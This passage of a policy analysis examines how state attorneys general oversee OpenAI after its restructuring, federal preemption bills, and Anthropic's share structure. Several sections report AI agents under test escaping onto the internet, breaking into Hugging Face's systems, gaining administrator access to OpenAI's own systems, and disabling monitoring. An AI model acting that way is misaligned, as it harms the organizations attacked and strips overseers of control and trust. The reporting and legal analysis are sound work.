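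One of the deals is a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a member of the nonprofit's safety committee when the recapitalization closed, all held shares in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Eyes On OpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits, asked Bonta to investigate the contract. California presumes that self-dealing harms a charity, but the buyer here was presumably the company, so a charity case would have to focus on whether the nonprofit's directors had supervised the company properly. The securities regulator could make OpenAI disclose the conflict to investors, but that would do little for the charity.

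### The states' response to the July attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Two weeks later, the Iowa Attorney General and others sent the company a joint letter about it (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The group included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In mid-August, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

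Alabama, one of the 15, announced its own investigation on 24 August. Its subpoena cites section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama, part of the state's deceptive trade practices law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "OpenAI" there to include the Foundation and its board members, so the state could request the nonprofit's records without using charity law.

California and Delaware, the two states that had agreements with OpenAI, acted later, at least in public. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware's subpoena became public on 2 November, when Baker reported it. Both offices may have asked questions privately before then, because their agreements entitled them to meet OpenAI's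 executives, a right Alabama did not have.

It is not clear which legal power Jennings used for the subpoena. Her office supervises charities and enforces consumer law, and either role could justify a demand for documents. If she relied on charity law, Delaware would be the only state known to be treating the July attack as a possible failure by the nonprofit's directors. If she relied on consumer law, she was doing much the same as Alabama.

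Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they shared counsel and that their complaints had long passages in common. The suits mainly accuse OpenAI of endangering children and misleading adults about ChatGPT's safety. The July attack gave the states a further complaint, which the Associated Press used in its headline, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

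Some of the eight states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This would interfere with OpenAI's research much more than the October 2025 agreements do, because the agreements mention stopping a model's release but not its training. The states would first have to persuade a judge that laws against deceiving consumers can support such an order.

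Earlier cases about social media probably influenced these lawsuits more than OpenAI's restructuring did. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the claims resemble those the states had settled with Meta in August 2026. The states might well have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children even if the company had never been a charity.

### California's complaint

Bonta's lawsuit is the most important of these for charity law because his office had negotiated the conditions. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the state's Civil Code on public nuisances, which are conditions that harm or endanger a whole community.

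Bonta argues that OpenAI violated the unfair competition law by misleading its customers and the public. OpenAI had said that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that the company removed safeguards during testing, failed to follow its own policies, and in the weeks before the attack "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped. The state could try to prove this by comparing OpenAI's statements with its internal records, without having to show how safe an AI model ought to be.

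The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announces the suit, features the same argument prominently. A judge would have to decide whether developing an AI model can be a nuisance at all, and then how much risk OpenAI must remove. OpenAI could reply that developers need to test models without safeguards to learn what they can do. The complaint partly addresses this by focusing on where and how OpenAI ran the tests, in an environment that agents could escape and with too little supervision.

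Bonta also alleges that the July attack was one of many incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not define loss of control, so the total may include minor cases. Some of the other incidents they describe were serious, including intrusions into foreign government databases that held health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

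The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires it to provide timely information about its operations for the regular meetings. If Bonta's account is right, neither the agreement nor the subpoenas got him the information he wanted.

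The two laws cited on the complaint's front page are not charity laws, and its opening paragraphs do not mention the October 2025 agreement or the nonprofit's mission. They describe OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and treat the Foundation and the company as a single defendant. Bonta could still bring charity law into the case, because the unfair competition law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets him rely on violations of other laws.

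The attorney general made limited use of the agreement, although his complaint accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is very close to what the agreement was meant to prevent. There are good practical reasons to rely on other laws. The company that ran the tests did not sign the agreement, and OpenAI had not released the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, so the safety committee's power to halt a release did not clearly apply. A charity claim would also depend on the directors' motives, while the consumer claim can rest on what OpenAI told the public.

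The laws Bonta chose also provide penalties that the agreement does not. He is seeking civil penalties, a court order to change the practices he considers risky, and the surrender of any profits OpenAI made from them. If the Foundation had to pay any of this itself, the money would come out of assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting as the state's supervisor of charities. He could avoid that by collecting from the company, though the Foundation would still lose something as a shareholder.

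OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

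The first part of this response is a weak defense against the deception claim. Other labs may well have the same trouble controlling their models, but that doesn't show OpenAI told the truth about its own precautions. The second part is a stronger defense against the obstruction charge. Bonta cites some incidents that OpenAI identified itself, and Boone notes that he also relies on OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally had disabled monitoring. But a company can publish a lot about its failures and still refuse to give investigators a full list.

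The case may eventually produce evidence for a charity claim. If it goes forward, Bonta's lawyers can ask for emails and board records, as Musk's lawyers did, and these could show whether the nonprofit's directors knew about the risks.

### What the regular meetings could have revealed

The Not For Private Gain campaigners had thought the agreements might make state oversight more active, because OpenAI's executives would have to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly. On that schedule, at least two meetings should have taken place before July 2026, but there is no public sign that either state got early warning from them.

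They could hardly have warned anyone about the attack if OpenAI's executives didn't know about it. Information about earlier incidents would have been more useful. Bonta wrote in November that OpenAI had only "recently" disclosed the figure of more than 80, which suggests that his office did not have it before the attack. But some of those incidents may have happened later, and the warning signs that the complaint describes appeared just weeks before the attack, possibly after the last meeting.

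In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had advised the attorneys general not to rely only on OpenAI's own account of whether it was complying. The July attack illustrates the weakness of relying on executives, who cannot report problems they have missed. To find such problems, a state would need access to incident logs or to the staff who monitor the models, or reports from outside inspectors.

### How far OpenAI kept to the conditions

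OpenAI appears to have met the conditions that outsiders can check most easily, but the evidence is much less clear for the conditions on how its directors make decisions.

| Condition | Evidence from the first year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California | Florida's June 2026 complaint still gave San Francisco as the Foundation's base | Apparently met |
| Safety committee's chair stays off the company's board | Zico Kolter still served only the nonprofit in October 2026 | Met |
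| Second director serves only the nonprofit within a year | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 | Met |
| Company publishes the Charter | The Charter was on OpenAI's website in September 2026 | Met |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Two bank executives joined the board in July 2026, but the board itself judges independence | Disputable |
| Company has strong conflict-of-interest policies | Three insiders held shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed its contract | Unclear |
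| State receives timely information | California accuses OpenAI of withholding details of incidents | Disputed |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | California alleges that OpenAI put growth first | Disputed |

The Cerebras contract does not prove a breach. Directors often have outside investments, and a company can manage the conflict by having them stay out of the decision. It is not clear whether Altman and D'Angelo did so.

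*OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, is much more critical of OpenAI's first year. It appears to be the work of the Eyes On OpenAI coalition, which had opposed the basic arrangement from the start. The report describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own, and the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, says the coalition sent him a letter that year asking whether OpenAI was honoring the agreement.

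The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It is right about the overlap between the nonprofit and for-profit boards. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two executives who joined in July, sit on both boards, so OpenAI added two shared directors that summer before it added one who serves only the nonprofit.

Some of the report card's claims about safety are less well supported. It says that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the restructuring, but that change was in the nonprofit's tax returns, not in its legally binding mission. Its summary also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its longer explanation dates these losses over about two years, and OpenAI broke up two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. The loss of the Preparedness team shortly before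 the July attack is a fairer criticism of the first year.

In November 2025, the Not For Private Gain campaigners named five signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously, some of which went beyond what the states had required. OpenAI did best on their request for a new, independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise, which Christiano has.

The agreement required OpenAI to appoint somebody by late October regardless of the July attack, so the attack probably did not cause Christiano's appointment. It may have affected the choice of person, since appointing an AI safety expert was an obvious way to reassure people. The report card suggests that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity, because it came soon after the attack and "just barely" before the deadline, but OpenAI had almost seven weeks to spare. Christiano joined too late to influence the testing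 that led to the attack.

Another of the campaigners' signs was whether the safety committee would get full-time staff and outside experts. The report card says watchdogs have questioned whether OpenAI provided them, but its source is the campaigners' own November 2025 statement. They published it within weeks of the deal, too early to show whether the committee got either over the following year.

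The campaigners also wanted the nonprofit to have a chief executive who was independent of the company and understood AI safety, and they thought Altman should be ineligible. It is unclear whether the Foundation has appointed such a person. They also hoped that directors who sit on both boards would take their separate duties seriously, and suggested that OpenAI explain in its public reports how those directors do so. Without that explanation, outsiders have little evidence beyond who sits on each board.

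Their last sign was greater openness, and OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In September 2026 it reported several more safety incidents and set up a process for disclosing them. But it still has not published the terms of the Foundation's warrant or the 2024 resolution on the safety committee, both of which the campaigners requested. It is also unclear whether the company has published the annual mission report that the states required.

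In its letter, Eyes On OpenAI asked Bonta to judge for himself whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, and to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the stock market listing. His office can check compliance better than any outside group because it can demand the documents that OpenAI has kept private. But it could check compliance without publishing its findings.

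## The limits of attorney general oversight and the laws proposed to fill them

Bonta and Jennings could bargain with OpenAI over its board and safety committee because a charity controls the company. No charity controls Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic, so the two officials had no comparable influence over how those companies make decisions. Campaigners in California tried to tighten the law on charities that own AI technology, but by early December 2026 none of their proposals appeared to have become law. Legislators and developers were putting more effort into rules for every large developer, and the main federal proposals would override some state laws.

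### How far each power reaches

Charity law gives an attorney general the most say over a developer's decisions, because the state can ask whether directors served the mission. But that law does not apply to Anthropic, because the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a charity.

Consumer law applies to any company that deals with a state's residents. A state can use it against a developer that misleads people about its precautions, but not against one that honestly says it will put profit first. Public nuisance law could also apply to any developer, if the courts accept Bonta's use of it.

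California's SB 53, an AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to large developers of frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes these models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

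| Power | OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law | Covered through the Foundation | Not covered | Needs a charity in control |
| Consumer and nuisance law | Covered | Covered | State must show deception, unfair or unlawful conduct, or public harm |
| SB 53 | Covered | Covered if they meet the law's size tests, as all four probably do | Mostly requires disclosure |

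SB 53 covers many more companies than charity law does but requires less of them. Its disclosure rules did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by models still in testing, and OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

### Whether attorneys general suit the job

The main argument for relying on attorneys general is that they can act now, under existing laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, argued at a December 2026 panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia was defending state legislation, but his argument applies even better to attorneys general, who often don't need a new law.

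They can also demand documents and act again if a company breaks its promises. The day after the recapitalization, Lima-Strong noted that California and Delaware could revisit it if OpenAI broke its pledges. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company and has since subpoenaed and sued it.

Location matters too, as the nonprofits that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued. A company can move its headquarters or reincorporate in another state, but not quickly or quietly. This gives officials in its current states some leverage, though officials who want to keep the jobs may settle for weaker terms.

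Frazier made a detailed case against oversight by the attorneys general in May 2025. He thought it was a flaw that such a consequential decision rested with two state officials. Only Delaware's voters elect Jennings, though she was supposed to represent all of humanity. Frazier also argued that attorneys general had lost the resources and political will to hold large companies accountable, and that states probably lacked the capacity to handle some of the major issues in AI. If enforcement varied from state to state, investors could not predict it, and the largest labs could risk strained readings of the law at the expense of smaller competitors.

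His point about political will looks weaker after the states' lawsuits and investigations in 2026. But most attorneys general are elected, and their offices have many other duties. Their interest may fade when news coverage declines, while OpenAI's agreement with California has no end date.

The argument about the attorney general's capacity is stronger. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) estimated that supervising technology charities and their companies through a new board with its own technical experts would likely cost California millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly more than $100 million. That estimate includes court costs and the board's other work, but it suggests that the job might require much more than a few lawyers.

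Federal oversight would not necessarily solve this problem. At the December panel, Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), questioned whether existing federal agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

Critics of the October 2025 deal also objected to how the states reached it. The public saw the final terms only after both states had accepted them, so outsiders had no chance to point out gaps in the text before OpenAI signed it, though private talks may well have helped the states get concessions. Orson Aguilar of Eyes On OpenAI told CalMatters that the deal showed how much influence a corporation has in pushing an agreement through, according to LAist. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation feared that it could set a precedent for startups to avoid taxes, presumably by starting as tax-exempt charities and moving their work into companies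 once it became valuable.

Frazier proposed a federal charter for frontier labs. A single authority, such as Congress, would review and approve each lab's corporate structure, and the public would have more opportunities to monitor the labs. This would answer the objection that two states decide for everyone, and it would cover developers that no charity controls. But it would require Congress to act, and in December 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Until Congress passes one, the main alternative to imperfect state supervision is very little supervision of corporate structure.

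### California's conversion bill and ballot measures

The first attempt to change the law came before the recapitalization, in March 2025, when Diane Papan, a Democratic member of California's Assembly, introduced language in a bill, AB 501, that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reported that the bill covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. The bill would have barred them from becoming business corporations and from selling assets with a total market value above $100 million.

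The limit on asset sales mattered because a ban on conversion alone might not have covered a restructuring carried out through a subsidiary, as Blue Cross of California's was.

The proposal lasted less than two weeks. On 3 April Papan amended AB 501 without an announcement, replacing everything about nonprofits with rules on aircraft liens, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that he had signed a petition for the original version, along with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Marcus repeated a rumor that Altman had called Papan just before the change, but gave no evidence for it.

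AB 501 became law on 27 September 2026, but CalMatters' *AB 501* lists it as a measure on "lawsuits, liens, and other encumbrances". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 501*, amends California's civil procedure and commercial codes and does not regulate nonprofit conversions.

After the recapitalization closed, campaigners tried to bypass the legislature through California's initiative process, which lets citizens put a proposed statute to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. On 1 December 2025 Poornima Ramarao filed an initiative on charitable research organizations, which the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity sponsored, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The original text covered organizations with more than $1 billion in assets and a stated mission of research for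 the benefit of humanity or the public good, a description that few organizations fit as well as OpenAI. It would have let a new state board reverse any conversion to for-profit status since 1 January 2024.

Ramarao's initiative was then amended. Under the new version, a seven-member board would supervise research and technology charities that had changed form or transferred significant assets, along with the companies that received those assets. The board could hold public hearings, investigate and impose penalties, but the Legislative Analyst's Office did not list a power to reverse conversions in its January 2026 analysis.

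Some of the provisions would have fixed weaknesses in OpenAI's agreement with California. A charity would have had to get a court's approval, rather than just give notice, before giving up control of its company. The board and a court, as well as the attorney general, would have had to approve any change to a conversion agreement.

The initiative also set penalties ranging from up to $25,000 a month for missing reports to up to $20 million for evading the law. A company that broke a conversion agreement could have owed the full market value of its assets. If neither the board nor the attorney general was pursuing a violation, a member of the public could have sued and kept between a quarter and half of the money recovered. This would have made the public less dependent on one official's willingness to act, but it could also have encouraged weak lawsuits from people hoping for a share.

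The proposal went well beyond protecting charitable assets. According to the official summary in the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), covered developers of advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding their technology's capabilities. OpenAI would have had to wait for permission, while Google and Anthropic would not. A rule that strict makes more sense if it applies to every developer, because otherwise it mainly shifts the work to competitors. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned that parts of the measure might be unconstitutional.

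Supporters needed 546,651 valid signatures, which the state had to verify by 25 June 2026. There is no public sign that the measure qualified for the November ballot.

Two related initiatives did not reach the ballot either. One would have regulated AI companies classed as "public benefit corporations" or nonprofits under California law, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. These companies would have had to show that they benefited the public, help workers displaced by AI, and get a commission's approval before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities. In California, "public benefit corporation" usually means an ordinary charity. If the measure used the term that way, it would not have covered Delaware PBCs such as Anthropic. The other initiative would have created a separate AI safety commission, according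 to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

As of early December 2026, neither state appears to have passed a later law on converting AI charities, so the next AI charity that wants to restructure will face much the same statutes as OpenAI did.

### Developers ask for rules on themselves

On 21 August 2026, about a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed an earlier safety bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it. The Next Web, drawing on a Politico report, described OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

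OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not obviously the incident in which, according to Bonta's complaint, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also proposed stronger cybersecurity requirements to stop models from getting around internal controls, which would partly fill that gap.

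With the legislative session in its final days, Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the changes failed. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company separately backed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules.

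OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought this sounded like ordinary federalism, but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, was more critical of the industry, noting that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

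A developer has good reason to want rules that also bind its competitors. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. OpenAI's safety committee faces this problem whenever it considers delaying a model, because OpenAI's rivals have not signed the October 2025 agreements. A rule binding all developers would make it harder for the committee to defend a risky release by pointing to a less careful competitor.

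In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more extensive federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. His proposals apply to frontier labs whether or not a charity controls them. They also cover training, which the October 2025 agreements do not clearly let anyone stop.

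OpenAI's restructuring probably had little to do with these requests. OpenAI made its request after the July attack. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the debate in Washington had changed in the spring, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Both events made people worry about what models could do, which a company's legal form did not seem to affect much.

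### What federal preemption would take from the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The leading preemption proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The version described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. The bill's targets include SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

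Generally applicable laws, laws protecting children, and rules for businesses that deploy AI would remain in force. Charity and consumer law are both generally applicable, so Bonta should be able to keep supervising the OpenAI Foundation and continue his lawsuit. California would lose most of its ability to write its own disclosure and reporting rules for developers, including the stronger incident rules that OpenAI requested.

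The act's effect on another state agreement like OpenAI's is less clear. If an attorney general demanded incident reports in return for not opposing a restructuring, the developer might later argue that the act forbids this kind of new obligation. The state could reply that it was enforcing charity law and that the developer had agreed to the terms.

The act would also let attorneys general who opted in receive incident reports and enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State frontier laws cap liability at $1 million to $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the act, a developer that failed to publish its safety framework for 30 days could face a federal penalty of up to $30 million. The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic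 risk.

Anthropic's draft bill would take more power from the states than the FRONTIER Act would. Anthropic circulated the draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would override much the same state laws, but according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's safety committee approved a release that it believed could cause a catastrophe, Bonta might still be able to sue over the directors' breach of duty, but a California judge might not be able to halt the release.

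The draft would instead give the federal government a narrow power to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Calvin objected that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

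The draft was awkward for Anthropic, which in June had asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law (Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending narrow preemption. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. He promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought that even with changes, Anthropic was offering to trade the states' powers for a federal standard that was far too weak.

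Others think that overriding state laws is one of the main benefits of a federal law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a similar argument at the December panel and added that small businesses might withdraw from states with difficult rules. That concern is reasonable for rules on ordinary AI products, but it's weaker for laws like SB 53, whose main duties fall on a few very large developers.

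Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. But he opposed a proposed three-year block on state laws, because three years is "a lifetime in AI". Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI rules. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Trump administration had tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, it told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules would override some state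 AI laws. EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

These measures could not repeal a state law, but federal pressure may have had an effect. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. In Utah, Fiefia's bill on frontier AI died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

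The FRONTIER Act may also become more favorable to the states. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. California could then keep or pass stronger rules for every large developer, though someone would still have to decide which state laws counted as more protective.

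## How Anthropic divided control between a trust, its founders and public shareholders

No charity controls Anthropic, so its commitment to its mission depends mostly on its charter, which sets out who can vote on what. In November 2026 it listed its shares on the stock market under a new charter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries a majority of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election of the other three directors. The public can buy ordinary shares, but their votes usually matter only when the founders cannot agree.

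### The trust before the listing

A PBC's directors may lean toward profit if only investors can replace them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against public benefit when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. When its Series C funding round closed, Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, and gave it only to the trust. The trust has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

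The trust's power grew in stages. Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that it could at first elect one of five directors, and would gain a second and then a third as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic also had to warn the trustees before it took certain major actions. By February 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" to protect investors. The required supermajority would increase over time, because a firm commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

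The failsafe attracted most of the early criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an article from the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. This is a good objection, because investors are most likely to want an override when the trustees do something expensive, which is also when the trust is supposed to be useful. But it matters a lot whether an override takes 51% of the votes or 90%.

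Another AI Lab Watch article, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quoted a clause from the charter that required approval from one of two groups. The first was the holders of 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock. The second combined the founders' voting stock, half of the earliest preferred stock (the kind that venture investors usually buy) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

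These majorities did not seem to be enough, because under the article's interpretation the trust's stock would last forever unless the trust agreed to convert it. That did not match Anthropic's public description of an override that worked without the trustees. The article suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the separate trust agreement, which was still private.

The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, shortly before the listing, left the same puzzle. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that converting the trust's stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, and urged Anthropic to publish it. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed the trust and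 founder agreements with its listing documents, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The complaint about secrecy was therefore much weaker by the time the public could buy shares.

loops also noticed a more ordinary weakness. Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For about five months the trust had the right to a majority of the board without having one. Anthropic's prospectus words this carefully, promising the trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, which means seats and not the people sitting in them.

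### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described the new arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. The preliminary prospectus in that filing fairly describes the structure as "novel".

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
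| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The "general vote" covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' 50.1% stays the same however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. The trust's power and the founders' apply to different decisions, so it would be a mistake to add them as if both were percentages of one vote, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out.

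The founders also own ordinary stock, about 240 million Class A shares each when Anthropic filed, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the seven held about 9% of the company, based on the share count implied by its valuation. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do, they will together own about 2% of Anthropic and still control the general vote. With less money at stake, the founders could be more willing to accept losses for the sake of safety, but other people would bear nearly all the cost of their mistakes.

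Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities, under two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the filed documents. These votes make little difference while the founders agree, since they already have a majority.

The largest outside investors have no general vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, all or nearly all of it in Class N shares. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who bought Amazon's shares could get a general vote that Amazon does not have.

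These companies may have other ways to influence Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and several of its shareholders are also its suppliers. Some of Google's funding depends on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo. If the board held back a model for safety reasons and sales fell, Anthropic could therefore lose financing as well as income, regardless of how votes are divided. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' having such contractual rights doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

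Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into what it calls its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The trust does not own these shares, so its trustees avoid the conflict of interest that the OpenAI Foundation's stake creates.

### A shareholder proposal, a removal and an amendment

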